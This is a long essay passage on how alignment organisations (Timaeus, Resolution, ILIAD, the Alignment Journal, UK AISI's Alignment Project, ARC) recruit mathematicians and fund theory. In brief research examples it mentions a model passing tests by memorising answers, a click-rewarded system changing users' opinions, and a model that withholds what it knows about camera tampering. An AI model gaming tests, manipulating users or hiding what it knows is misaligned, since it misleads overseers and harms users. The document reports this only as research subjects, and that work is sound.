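Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who also works on the mathematics of learning, reviewed the developmental interpretability agenda on LessWrong. She considers it one of the most interesting in the field because it tries to understand deep learning directly and has a powerful mathematical tool for doing so. Among her reservations is its emphasis on phase transitions. She thinks the theory's potential to explain generalisation, meaning how a network behaves on inputs it hasn't seen, should be central instead, because an alignment method that works only on the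 training data is useless.

Timaeus has moved some way towards this view. In early 2024, it announced a new line of research on how a network's internal structures affect its behaviour when the inputs change. That autumn, Hoogland told Filan that developmental interpretability was only one part of the wider program.

Kosoy also thinks the theory lacks two pieces. One is a link between ideal Bayesian learning, which no computer can carry out at scale, and a practical algorithm such as SGD. The other is an explanation of what makes real network architectures special, since the theory applies to singular models in general. She writes that if somebody found both, SLT would become "straightforwardly the theory for understanding deep learning".

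Murfet accepts the first gap and doesn't expect anyone to close it soon. He replies that λ is useful anyway, because it also describes how the loss changes when the weights move slightly, however the network was trained. In one small model that the group studied closely, SGD did follow the path that the Bayesian theory predicts. He expects the gap to seem unimportant in practice if the measurements keep matching structures that researchers can confirm by other means. This is a reasonable defense of λ as a measurement, but it gives up part of what drew mathematicians to the theory. Without the link to SGD, a theorem about λ describes a Bayesian learner that nobody uses, and the evidence that it matters for real networks comes from experiments.

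The second gap has had less attention. Murfet says that the theory still explains little about deep networks with nonlinearities, which include every modern language model. Most of the exact results concern simpler models, such as matrix factorisation.

Joar Skalse, another alignment researcher, criticised the theory in a LessWrong post that prompted one of Filan's questions to Murfet. The quick version of the theory is that networks generalise because redundancy lowers their effective number of parameters. Filan pointed out that the explanation also depends on which functions the redundant settings produce, and Murfet agreed that the matter is subtle. The theory does give a precise result for a Bayesian learner, whose error on new data exceeds the best achievable by about λ/n. With n = 10,000 data points, the excess is 0.00005 for the singular model with two parameters and 0.0001 for the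 ordinary one. Murfet doesn't claim that this result holds for a network trained by SGD.

When Timaeus launched, a reader asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur in networks larger than toy models. Many loss curves drop suddenly, but this can happen for reasons unrelated to the theory. One of the team conceded that nobody had yet, but said they could be "reasonably confident" anyway. Timaeus's own results have since partly supported the reader's doubt. The stages it found in the small language model were real but not necessarily fast when measured in training steps. Timaeus started calling them "developmental stages", which is a weaker claim than the sudden jumps in the formula and harder to refute.

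It is also uncertain whether stages matter in the largest systems, whose loss falls smoothly. Murfet suspects that a large network goes through many local transitions at once. One part may be stuck on some skill while another memorises the names of US presidents, so the total loss keeps falling. His group's preliminary results for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, showed stages similar to those in the smaller network, but GPT-2 Small is tiny beside current systems.

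The most serious doubt is whether this work makes AI systems safer. Murfet thinks it was still fair in 2023 to wonder whether the theory was a "nerd-snipe", a puzzle that diverts clever people from more important work. In early 2025, Timaeus wrote that its scientific results didn't yet establish a benefit for safety, and that it hoped to demonstrate concrete improvements in current models within six to twelve months. The papers it published by January 2026 are mostly about measuring and explaining networks. They may lead to safer systems, but nobody has demonstrated this yet.

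### Murfet's move and the founding of Resolution

According to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, Murfet gave up tenure and left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus. For a meeting organiser, this is an excellent result, since a senior mathematician brought his expertise and several students with him.

By February 2025, joint work with the UK AI Security Institute was under way on whether λ could be used to detect that a model had passed a test by memorising the answers, and on how far someone stealing a model could compress its weights. The institute's alignment team also hoped that SLT would help show that training reaches the honest strategy in debate.

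In June 2026, members of that team and Timaeus announced a joint non-profit called Sequent, which was soon renamed Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, leads it, and the founding team also includes Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Jacob Pfau. They expect to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many in Berkeley. They argue that researchers in separate organisations exchange ideas perhaps every six months, which is too slow if superintelligent AI is only a few years away.

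In their account, SLT could show which parts of training most influence a model's behaviour, but not what that behaviour should be. They hope to get that from debate and similar methods. They also write that none of the existing non-profits working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train the largest models, a judgement that covers Timaeus.

The founders dropped the name after two weeks, when they learned that a friend had just started a company called Sequent. "Resolution" refers partly to the resolution of singularities, the procedure that gives λ = 1/2 in the example of the cross.

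Resolution then received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. The confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. The total is more than a thousand times Timaeus's first grant, although it also pays for debate and other research unrelated to SLT.

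Resolution will probably do less than Timaeus to bring in newcomers. Resolution's founders want experienced researchers and don't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. They acknowledge this could reduce opportunities for early-career researchers and hope other organisations will train them. Resolution also has only a small budget for grants, unlike UK AISI's Alignment Project.

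### How much the meetings caused

The June 2023 summit came before all of this, but Murfet was already committed to the theory. He had trained as an algebraic geometer. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and an early paper on how networks improve with scale convinced him that deep learning had scientific content. He opened Watanabe's book, decided that geometry couldn't possibly be so useful for statistics, and put it away. He later returned to it, and he and Wei were studying the theory well before the summit. He was also running online seminars on it.

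Murfet's interest in alignment began with an email from Gietelink Oldenziel asking whether the theory was relevant to it. Murfet ignored the first message and, after Gietelink Oldenziel wrote again, initially answered no. He changed his mind after reading more about alignment and watching AI improve. Conversations with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student who cared about the problem, also influenced him.

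His motives for doing mathematics also changed. He had seen his work as adding a brick to a wall that people build together over centuries, so that the next result comes sooner. This became harder to believe in once he expected machines to do the same work for a few cents. A workshop is unlikely to give someone that kind of reason, but it could give someone who already has it something to do next.

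The origins of Timaeus are also linked to the summit, since one version of its launch announcement dates the start of planning to June 2023, the month of the summit. The founders may have decided to start an organisation because the summit went well, or they may have organised the summit as its first event. Hoogland had already trained in the MATS program under Hubinger, who helped to fund Timaeus.

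The summit probably made an existing collaboration larger and faster. It gave the group a deadline for turning loose ideas into an agenda, and the recorded lectures made it easier for others to join. Without it, Murfet and Gietelink Oldenziel would probably have continued through seminars and email, with fewer people and perhaps less money. The later meetings may have mattered more than the first, because they brought some of the same people together several times in five months. But Timaeus also kept the group together between meetings by paying researchers, running a chat server and maintaining software that newcomers could use. No comparison separates the effects of the meetings from those of Timaeus.

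### How many mathematicians stayed

The other test is how many visiting mathematicians, apart from the founders and Murfet, were still working on alignment a year or more later. In October 2023, Timaeus listed nine active collaborators. Five already worked on AI safety, and the other four were academics: Wei, a statistician; Tom Burns, a neuroscientist at Brown University; Calin Lazaroiu, a mathematical physicist in Madrid and Bucharest; and Simon Pepin Lehalleur, an algebraic geometer at the University of Amsterdam.

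Only Pepin Lehalleur clearly passes the test. He is the first author of the group's 2025 position paper on how the theory could contribute to alignment, which was published more than a year after the Oxford conference. Even so, it isn't clear that he became involved through a meeting, because Murfet describes him as a friend and people at his own university helped with the Amsterdam workshop.

Wei has also contributed, but she was Murfet's colleague and was working on the theory before the summit. Lazaroiu and Burns don't appear in Timaeus's later progress reports, though they may have continued elsewhere. So the count is one, or two with Wei. It could rise if Timaeus named the senior researchers who stayed in Oxford for the extra two days.

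The meetings seem to have worked better at bringing safety researchers into the theory than at bringing mathematicians into safety. Of the five safety researchers on the list, Carroll became first author of the paper on memorising and generalising, and Zach Furman joined Timaeus as a research assistant and helped test the estimates of λ. Both had to learn difficult mathematics, but neither had to leave an established career in another field, as a visiting mathematician would.

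Some mathematicians may also be helping alignment research without having joined the field. Mathematicians continue to publish papers on how to compute learning coefficients, and the results could be useful to Resolution whether or not those mathematicians care about AI. If so, counting only the people who moved into alignment understates what a meeting about an exact theory can achieve. Nobody has tried to find out how many of those papers began with someone who watched the summit's lectures.

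Timaeus was still trying to recruit mathematicians at the end of 2025. With Monash University and the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute, it supported a six-week program in Sydney on the mathematics of AI safety, from 3 November to 12 December. According to the program description on Timaeus's home page, many mathematicians want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point into the subject". One of the organisers' main aims was to agree on a set of guiding questions, two and a half years after the summit in Berkeley had offered mathematicians a theory to work on.

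## Open conferences for mathematicians: ILIAD

The organisers of the Sydney program thought mathematicians had no clear way into alignment. ILIAD, a conference held in Berkeley every August since 2024, offers them several by presenting different mathematical approaches instead of teaching everyone the same theory. Its organisers include Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who first asked Murfet whether SLT had anything to do with alignment, and the physicist Jess Riedel. Anyone can apply to attend.

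| Conference | Dates | Attendance | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILIAD | 28 August–3 September 2024 | About 120 | Five organised tracks and participants' own sessions |
| ODYSSEY | 25–29 August 2025 | More than 100 | Participants' own sessions and talks on accepted papers |
| AENEID | 3–7 August 2026 | 150–200 planned | Participants' own sessions |

The 2024 figure is the organisers' own count. They have given only a round number for 2025, and the 2026 figure comes from ILIAD's *Announcing*, published before the event.

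Tickets are free, and participants can ask for help with travel and accommodation, though ILIAD warned in 2025 that it might not be able to help everyone. All three conferences took place at Lighthaven, a venue run by the team behind LessWrong. According to *Announcing ILIAD*, it has beds for about 60% of participants, in shared rooms. Those who stay on site can also spend evenings and breakfasts together, but senior professors may not want to share a room with a stranger.

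SLT was one of the five tracks in 2024. Another covered computational mechanics, a theory pioneered by the physicist James Crutchfield, which studies how much of a process's past an observer must remember to predict its future as well as possible. An observer of fair coin flips needs to remember nothing, while an observer of a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 needs to remember one bit, the last digit. Language models also predict what comes next, so the theory suggests what to look for inside them.

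Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind led a track on causal incentives, which uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out what an agent would gain by controlling. For example, a system rewarded for clicks may have a reason to change its users' opinions if those opinions affect what they click on. The agent foundations track continued the work of MIRI's early workshops, using decision theory, logic and game theory to study how an ideal agent would reason. In the fifth track, the independent researcher John Wentworth asked how these subjects fit together.

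An information theorist at the SLT summit would have had to learn some algebraic geometry before contributing much. At ILIAD, they could start with the track closest to their subject and visit the others later.

### What an unconference asks of a newcomer

At ILIAD, a newcomer can announce a session on their own subject, whereas a guest at an Alignment Workshop speaks only if the organisers offer a slot. The newcomer can ask the alignment researchers who attend which alignment problems the subject might help with. This makes the newcomer the expert in the room, which is more comfortable for a professor than sitting through introductory talks. Such sessions can also be small enough for real conversation, as at Scialog, but people who choose their own sessions can easily spend five days with those they already know.

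The format also demands a lot of newcomers, who have to pick sessions by title, often without recognising the vocabulary or the session leader's name, while regulars know whose session to go to. At another unconference, described in Benn's *Califlorence Climate reflections and takeaways*, 40 of the 61 participants led or co-led a session. At that rate, a meeting of 120 would have nearly 80 session leaders, or up to 16 sessions a day over five days. Academics who must explain the trip to a head of department also don't have much of a programme to show.

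The organisers of the first ILIAD offered the tracks partly because, as they admitted, "freedom can be scary". Their announcements for 2025 and 2026 list topics but no tracks or track leaders, although the conference homepage later described the 2025 meeting as "multi-track". If they did drop the tracks, the change suited returning attendees.

Organisers can make it easier to take part. Nine days before his event, Benn asked everyone to introduce themselves by email and suggest sessions they could lead, then replied to almost all of them with comments. About 80% of those he encouraged personally volunteered to lead a session, compared with about 40% of the others. Some of that gap must exist because the people he encouraged had answered his email, and were probably keener. But writing the emails takes an organiser only an evening or two, and a newcomer who arrives with a session planned has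 a reason to talk to people on the first day.

### Who came, and who came back

ILIAD's organisers don't appear to have published the share of newcomers or returning participants for any year, but the people they named in advance give a rough idea.

ILIAD's organizers named 11 speakers for 2024. Nine already worked on alignment, including Murfet, Hoogland and Scott Garrabrant, whom MIRI had recruited through its workshops. The other two, Crutchfield and Fernando Rosas, study complex systems. For 2025, the announcement and a copy of the homepage in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance* together list 16 confirmed attendees, including eight of the 11 speakers from 2024. That is a higher rate of return than among the academics who spoke at the first Alignment Workshop.

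Crutchfield is on both lists, which makes him the best evidence that ILIAD has kept the interest of a senior academic from another field. But Paul Riechers and Adam Shai were already applying his theory to AI before the first conference, so he probably didn't need ILIAD to discover the connection.

The eight people named only in 2025 include Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, Andrew Critch and Richard Ngo, who had all worked on alignment for years. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University and the Santa Fe Institute, and Daniel Polani, a professor in England, look most like outsiders. That makes about two prominent outsiders each year. These lists are weak evidence about the other hundred or so participants, since organisers advertise the names most likely to attract applications, and a doctoral student in topology who was new to alignment wouldn't be on them. The 2026 announcement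 names nobody, so this rough check isn't possible for that year.

The way ILIAD finds participants also favours insiders. It advertises on LessWrong, meets at a venue run by LessWrong's team, and invites people who are already interested in mathematical approaches to alignment. In 2024, it received many more applications than it had places, and the organisers haven't said whether they gave newcomers any preference.

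ILIAD has probably served mainly as a meeting place for people already in the field. The researchers behind these approaches needed one, because they were scattered between Melbourne, London and California and had little reason to read each other's work. But the free tickets and open applications don't seem to have been enough to recruit mathematicians.

### Nine papers in eight months

Theorists who left Berkeley with a result had few places to publish it. Machine learning conferences tend to favour experiments, and a LessWrong post can attract comments within hours but counts for little in a university job application. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel wanted a venue between the two. They had noticed that game theory and cybernetics both benefited from an early conference followed by a journal. Several people warned them how much work it would be, but they decided to try a volume of proceedings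 first.

The first issue contained nine papers and came out at the end of April 2025, about eight months after the conference. The organisers called the delay "silly" and thought publication should have taken two months at most. They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise, which is especially damaging at a conference that covers both algebraic geometry and decision theory. They did receive enough submissions, which had been their main worry, and they were happy with the quality.

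They set the deadline for the second issue at 25 June 2025, two months before ODYSSEY, and invited researchers whose papers were provisionally accepted to give featured talks there. They offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", which appears beside the authors' own abstract and summarizes the paper for potential readers, including its weaknesses and its relation to earlier work.

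The Alignment Journal, which grew out of this experiment, puts the cost at about $850 per paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to respond to authors after the conference. The prospect of payment may have encouraged the prompt reports, or the conference may have given everyone a deadline. When the journal described the experiment, the organisers hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme.

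The organisers had expected arguments over the reviewer abstracts, but there were very few. The anonymous reviewer of Dunbar and Aaronson's paper on the no-coincidence conjecture described its result about activation functions as a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results. A reader from outside the field couldn't have learned this from the paper's own abstract. The reviewer's description also partly addresses academics' complaint that alignment researchers present old results as new.

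A second paper, by Abram Demski, concerns updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it made its observations. Demski asks when such an agent would choose to keep its own way of making decisions, and proves that in certain problems an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that anyone hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". He thought the paper's main contribution was a precise account of what counts as a fair decision problem. Herrmann had led the agent foundations track in 2024, so he was well qualified to judge the paper but was not an outsider to the field.

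### Does the journal exist?

The Alignment Journal has editors, rules and a year's funding, but by early September 2026 it had not announced any published papers. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) introduced it earlier that year in *An Alignment Journal* and hoped to take the first submissions in April at the earliest. In September, the journal was starting to invite submissions of selected papers, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

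Its criteria suit theorists. A paper's main claim must still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappears. The claim could be a theorem, a proof that something is impossible, or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The editors also want attempts at formalisation that failed for a clear reason, so a visitor who spends a semester at the Simons Institute discovering that a promising definition doesn't work could publish that finding.

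An early-career mathematician would still be taking a risk by publishing in the journal. Unlike the ILIAD proceedings, it doesn't let authors publish the same paper elsewhere, so they would have to give up a journal that hiring committees recognise for one the committees have never heard of. The editors' reputations may help. The senior board includes Murfet and Kosoy, who both spoke at the first ILIAD, but also Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London.

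MacKinlay and Riedel chose to found a journal instead of a conference partly because conferences can draw reviewers from the people submitting papers, who in this case would be alignment researchers. They want specialists from neighbouring fields, and expect to pay them roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one draft scheme, a reviewer would earn $600 for reviewing a 20-page paper in less than three weeks, or $1,500 for an excellent review that was finished a week earlier and came with the reviewer abstract.

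This could reach established academics better than the conference does. An expert on Markov chains who wouldn't spend five days in Berkeley might well agree to check one proof, and would have to understand an alignment problem to do it. But nobody knows whether such reviewers would take any further interest. Some also can't accept the money, including many government employees and foreign students on education visas. The journal plans to let reviewers donate their fee, though it admits this is a much weaker incentive.

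Making the journal sound like an academic publication may also be difficult. One reader of the first announcement thought it was addressed to LessWrong, and cited phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" and "credibly status-accruing". One of the organisers replied that this was "just how we tend to talk", and promised more conventional wording.

### From conferences to courses

In 2026 the organisers moved into teaching. Iliad, the non-profit that now runs the conferences, had piloted a six-week residency for mathematicians and physicists with PIBBSS, a research fellowship program. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* lists a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. Iliad then split the residency into a course called the Iliad Intensive and a three-month mentored research fellowship.

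The first Intensive began in London in April 2026. Iliad describes four weeks of full-time study, with about six and a half hours of learning a day and a different subject each day. Participants study topics including singular learning theory, debate, backdoors and idealised agents through lectures, discussions, coding and mathematical exercises. This comes to about 130 hours, far more study time than the gaps between sessions at a five-day conference allow. Each participant receives $5,000 for travel and housing.

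Iliad chooses people mainly for their mathematical ability, but also considers research experience and motivation. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) says it will select applicants for the autumn programs by "estimated mathematical strength". Unlike the Alignment Workshops' application form, this criterion doesn't favour insiders, so a good mathematician who knows nothing about alignment can get into the Intensive.

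The organisers' actions suggest that they no longer expect a conference to teach people the subject, though they haven't said that the conferences failed to bring in newcomers, and they planned a larger one for 2026. An unconference works best for participants who already share a vocabulary, which they can learn at the Intensive. Iliad scheduled a three-week version of the Intensive at Lighthaven in August 2026, starting three days after the conference ended, although running it first would have prepared newcomers for the conference. Iliad may have had practical reasons for this order, or it may have hoped that people who enjoyed the conference would stay for the course.

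The change may have other explanations. Iliad (2026) justifies adding three more fellowship groups before the end of the year partly by arguing that "timelines are short" and that people should enter the field as soon as possible. It also cites the number and quality of applicants. If advanced AI may be only a few years away, an organiser can't spend several summers waiting for a professor to become interested.

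The Intensive reaches different newcomers from the senior academics MIRI wanted. Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants for the first course. Someone who had taken undergraduate calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis asked whether that was enough, and an organiser replied that it probably would have been in April. The fellowship is for more experienced people, mostly doctoral students and postdocs, and pays a monthly allowance of $6,000. Few professors could leave their teaching for a month, let alone three, and the allowance covers expenses rather than a salary.

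In March 2026, Iliad also held a smaller conference, Agent Foundations 2026, at Carnegie Mellon University, with places for about 35 people over five days, according to Udell, one of the organisers. Its size and focus on one subject make it more like the SLT conference in Oxford than ILIAD, and academics may find a university campus easier to visit than a venue run by the LessWrong team.

Teaching will probably soon take up more of Iliad's effort than conferences. If it has enough money and applicants, Iliad intends to run courses in both London and the San Francisco area every month in 2027. With 16 people on each, that would be nearly 400 a year, about three times the attendance of the first ILIAD. *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026) makes the lecture notes and exercises with solutions public, and about 20 people helped develop them. A mathematician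 who can't spend a month in London can work through them at home, but without anyone to ask for help.

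## Grants, visits and posts offered after a meeting

A mathematician who leaves a conference with an idea for an alignment project still has classes to teach and papers in their own field to finish. They are more likely to pursue the idea if somebody offers a next step, such as a short visit to an alignment group, a job or, as at Harvard and Scialog, the chance of a grant.

On 30 July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with over £15 million, a much larger fund than FLI's, and followed it with an Alignment Conference in central London from 29 to 31 October. Researchers in any discipline could win up to £1 million, and Amazon added up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that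 Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

### A call to people who write proofs

In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) advertised the invitation-only conference on a public chat server for users of Lean, a program that checks proofs. They could ask to be considered by sending an email. Irving wrote that a core theme of both the fund and the conference was to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification working on safety, including people who had never done so. UK AISI would pay some travel costs and allocate the limited places by "program fit".

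Irving suggested that Lean users could use ordinary software verification, which proves that a program meets its specification, to protect the computer systems that safety work depends on. They could also formalise the theorems of safety research, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues had done for debate. Both need skills that Lean users already have. The call appeared on their own forum, whereas ILIAD made its announcements on LessWrong. The one Lean user who replied in public asked, "Why complexity theory?", and Irving answered with links to the research agenda. Others may have written privately. UK AISI doesn't appear to have published how many people attended or how many were new to the subject.

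FLI's guests could respond to the talks with a proposal, but UK AISI took applications to its fund, the Alignment Project, before its conference, which made the fund less useful to newcomers than it looks. UK AISI's *How to apply* gives a first deadline of 10 September and a deadline of 15 October for full proposals from shortlisted teams. Anyone the conference persuaded to work on alignment had therefore missed the first deadline by seven weeks.

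Irving's message of 8 August probably mattered more to newcomers than the conference did, because readers had 33 days to send in an outline. The conference may have been more useful to people who had already applied. UK AISI planned to announce its decisions between 5 and 19 November, so successful applicants who attended could have met one another just before starting work. There is no public record of how many applicants it invited.

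### Sixty projects

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 applications, compared with about one in eight in FLI's 2015 competition. The winners work in mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. The UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, adds that the winners are in eight countries and that new partners had raised the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If the full £27 million went to the 60 projects, they received an average of £450,000 each.

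UK AISI hasn't said how many of the 60 teams were new to alignment, but it described three projects in detail. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economics professors, look most like the people Irving wanted. They study mechanism and information design, the economics of setting rules and deciding who learns what. Part of their project concerns "memory design". An AI system, unlike a person, can be made to forget a conversation on demand, which may give its designers ways to influence its behaviour that no employer or regulator has over people. Conitzer's proposal at the London Alignment Workshop, to use the game theory of forgetful players in safety tests, draws on a similar idea.

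The other two teams include people with earlier ties to the field. One is LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build his Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board. UK AISI says that it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of review, but does not say how it handled this one. The third team includes the Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli, who had lectured at the Simons Institute's boot camp. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists him among the recipients of $16.6 million that Open Philanthropy had recommended for alignment projects.

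Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two funded projects involving Benjamin Van Roy, who is on the senior board of the Alignment Journal. In one, he will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. In the other, the statistician John Duchi leads a team that will work out what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that four Canadian researchers won support, including two Amii fellows whose money came through Canada's AI safety institute.

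The October conference could hardly have led to these projects, since the researchers had all submitted their proposals before it opened, and none of them says it did. The money may well have changed what Bergemann and Morris work on, but for Bengio and Ganguli it more likely paid for work they already wanted to do.

### Relabelled projects

Grants of this size give researchers a strong reason to describe their existing work as alignment research, a worry Open Philanthropy had about FLI's much smaller grants. Ganguli's project with Eva Silverstein shows how hard it can be to tell whether this has happened. Silverstein and a colleague had already developed a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. With today's optimisers, nobody can predict which of many possible solutions a network will reach. Theirs follows a known probability distribution, so researchers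 could in principle predict the outcome and perhaps steer it.

The Stanford team will test whether the optimiser works at a meaningful scale and whether a change to the network makes training faster and better, which any company that trains models would like to know. They will also test whether they can steer training towards aligned solutions when misaligned ones are simpler. This last test clearly belongs to alignment, and the others have to come before it. A reviewer could reasonably see the project as relabelling or as a new use for an existing tool, and UK AISI hopes for many projects of the second kind.

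UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and the team's ability to deliver. Applicants had to pass all five, according to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). They also had to explain how their work was new and went beyond "incremental improvements". Each shortlisted team then spent three or four weeks revising its proposal with a UK AISI research sponsor. Sponsors had no seat on the final panel, so they couldn't argue for their own teams. Winners are paid monthly in arrears if they meet their milestones, typically have monthly calls with their sponsor, and must submit a final report.

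The payment rules guard against people who take the money and do something else. They do little about relabelling, because a team that was going to do the work anyway will meet its milestones easily. Help from the sponsor's alignment researchers can redirect a project towards a question that matters, but it can also teach applicants which words to use. The innovation test addresses relabelling most directly, though a new project can still be exactly what the team would have done without the grant. UK AISI didn't ask applicants what they would do if it turned them down. Checking which of the 41 shortlisted teams it rejected carried on with their projects could help to answer this.

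The same safeguards can shut out newcomers. UK AISI welcomed people "just beginning to explore" its research areas, but it told career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. If "the field" means alignment, few outsiders could meet this standard. If it means the applicant's own subject, Bergemann and Morris easily meet it, but a recent graduate doesn't. UK AISI also refused to pay for training because it expected teams to already have the skills they need.

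UK AISI recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if it funded them directly. A grant could pay for a doctoral student only while the project lasted, and it would end if the lead researcher moved to another university. These terms suit an established professor with a research group and a few spare months much better than a postdoc who wants to change fields and will soon be looking for a job.

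### When the organisers leave

UK AISI offered its grantees an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with throughout the project. Within months of the awards, several of the people best able to advise them had left. Irving, the institute's chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons but would continue to advise the institute. He then co-founded Resolution, and several colleagues from the alignment team went with him.

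The February announcements promised a second round of funding in the summer of 2026. By August, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The institute gave no reason. The departures are an obvious possible cause, but the government could have changed its priorities or wanted to see the first results.

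Theorists who heard about the fund too late in 2025 have had no second chance to apply. The grantees still have their funding, and those with two-year projects should be working into 2028. UK AISI doesn't appear to have said who now advises them. Resolution's founders write that they may make grants themselves in future, and they publish openly by default, so former sponsors could stay in touch with the teams. This contact would depend on goodwill, since the funding agreements are with UK AISI and its partners.

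### Two weeks at the Alignment Research Center

A visit requires much less of a newcomer than a grant application does. In late 2025, a physicist spent two weeks at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the Berkeley non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, and explained how the visit came about in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*.

The physicist got talking to Mike Winer, a postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton who also works with ARC, at a workshop on AI and physics at the City University of New York. They had contacts in common, and the physicist later realised that they had spoken on the phone years earlier, while applying to doctoral programs. Soon after the workshop, Winer came to Yale to give a talk on his work with ARC. The two went out for pizza, and Winer suggested a visit to ARC.

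The physicist had been curious about ARC since it opened in 2021, and had followed technical safety research until doctoral work took over in 2022. At that time ARC was best known for asking how to make a system report information that it holds internally but doesn't reveal in its output. For example, a model might predict what a bank's security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict normal footage even though it holds the information that the money has gone. The physicist found this convincing as philosophy but couldn't think of an experiment to run.

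By the time of the visit, ARC had a more concrete aim, that researchers should be able to learn at least as much about a model by understanding its mechanism as by running it on many inputs. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. It matters because running a model can't rule out very rare failures. To be 95% confident that a model does something terrible less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million runs without a failure. At a billion uses a day, a one-in-a-million failure rate would still mean a thousand failures daily. A rate of 1 in 10^30 would be safe enough, but nobody could run enough tests to confirm it.

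Understanding the mechanism might give such a guarantee. In the physicist's example, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability below 1 in 10^10. If the conditions are independent, the probabilities multiply to less than 1 in 10^30. The main difficulty is the assumption of independence. If one hidden cause can trigger all three, the true probability could be as high as 1 in 10^10, which at a billion uses a day means a failure about every ten days. Statistical mechanics fits ARC's problem unusually well because physicists trained in it spend years learning when it is safe to treat parts of a large system as independent.

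ARC gave the visiting physicist small projects that suited their background, and much of the daily work was arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. ARC shares a building with 15 to 20 other safety organisations, and the physicist sat at a different table at each meal to meet as many people as possible.

The New York workshop deserves some credit for the introduction, although Winer's talk at Yale might have led to it anyway. The physicist accepted because of an old interest in alignment, and shared contacts probably made the offer easier to make. Money seems to have mattered little, as the account mentions free meals and drinks but no stipend. The change in ARC's problems may have mattered most, because the physicist had looked at its work in 2022 and found nothing to work on.

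ARC's usual next step is a ten-week post as a visiting researcher, which can lead to a permanent job. A newcomer can therefore move from a conversation to a talk, a two-week visit, a ten-week post and a permanent job, and can stop at any stage without having wasted much time. The physicist went home less than a year ago hoping to keep working on the problems, so it is too early to call this a lasting collaboration.

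### Aaronson's group in Austin

Scott Aaronson got a job first and a grant later. When OpenAI recruited him in 2022, its alignment team was most excited about debate and wanted his help with it. He still hopes to contribute to debate, but he made the most progress on a problem he could state exactly, which was how to watermark AI-generated text. He proposed the watermark soon after he arrived, and it is his best-known result from his two years of leave. OpenAI never used it, partly because it feared that customers would move to a competitor. Google DeepMind has since put something very similar into its Gemini models.

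He could have gone back to quantum computing full time in 2024. His Coefficient Giving grant pays for the Austin group instead, although he describes his alignment work as "moonlighting". He spoke remotely on the first day of the London conference, and in the published version of his talk he advertised places for doctoral students and two-year fellowships for postdocs starting in autumn 2026. He also passed on ARC's advertisement for visiting researchers. People who missed the Alignment Project's deadline could therefore still apply for these openings, but the offers came from Texas and California and mostly suited people early in their careers.

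Aaronson asked the alignment researchers for problems as well as people, because he wants the group to be "a sort of theory consulting shop" for them. Eric Neyman of ARC, for example, asked how much the full record of a model's training would help in understanding the trained model and, if it would, whether a short summary of the record would work just as well.

Aaronson restated this without reference to AI. Let x be a long string, standing for the training data, and f(x) a much shorter one, standing for the model. Some facts about f(x) may be easy to compute from x but hard to compute from f(x) alone. The question is whether there is always a summary g(x), about as short as the model and easy to compute, that makes those facts easy to compute again.

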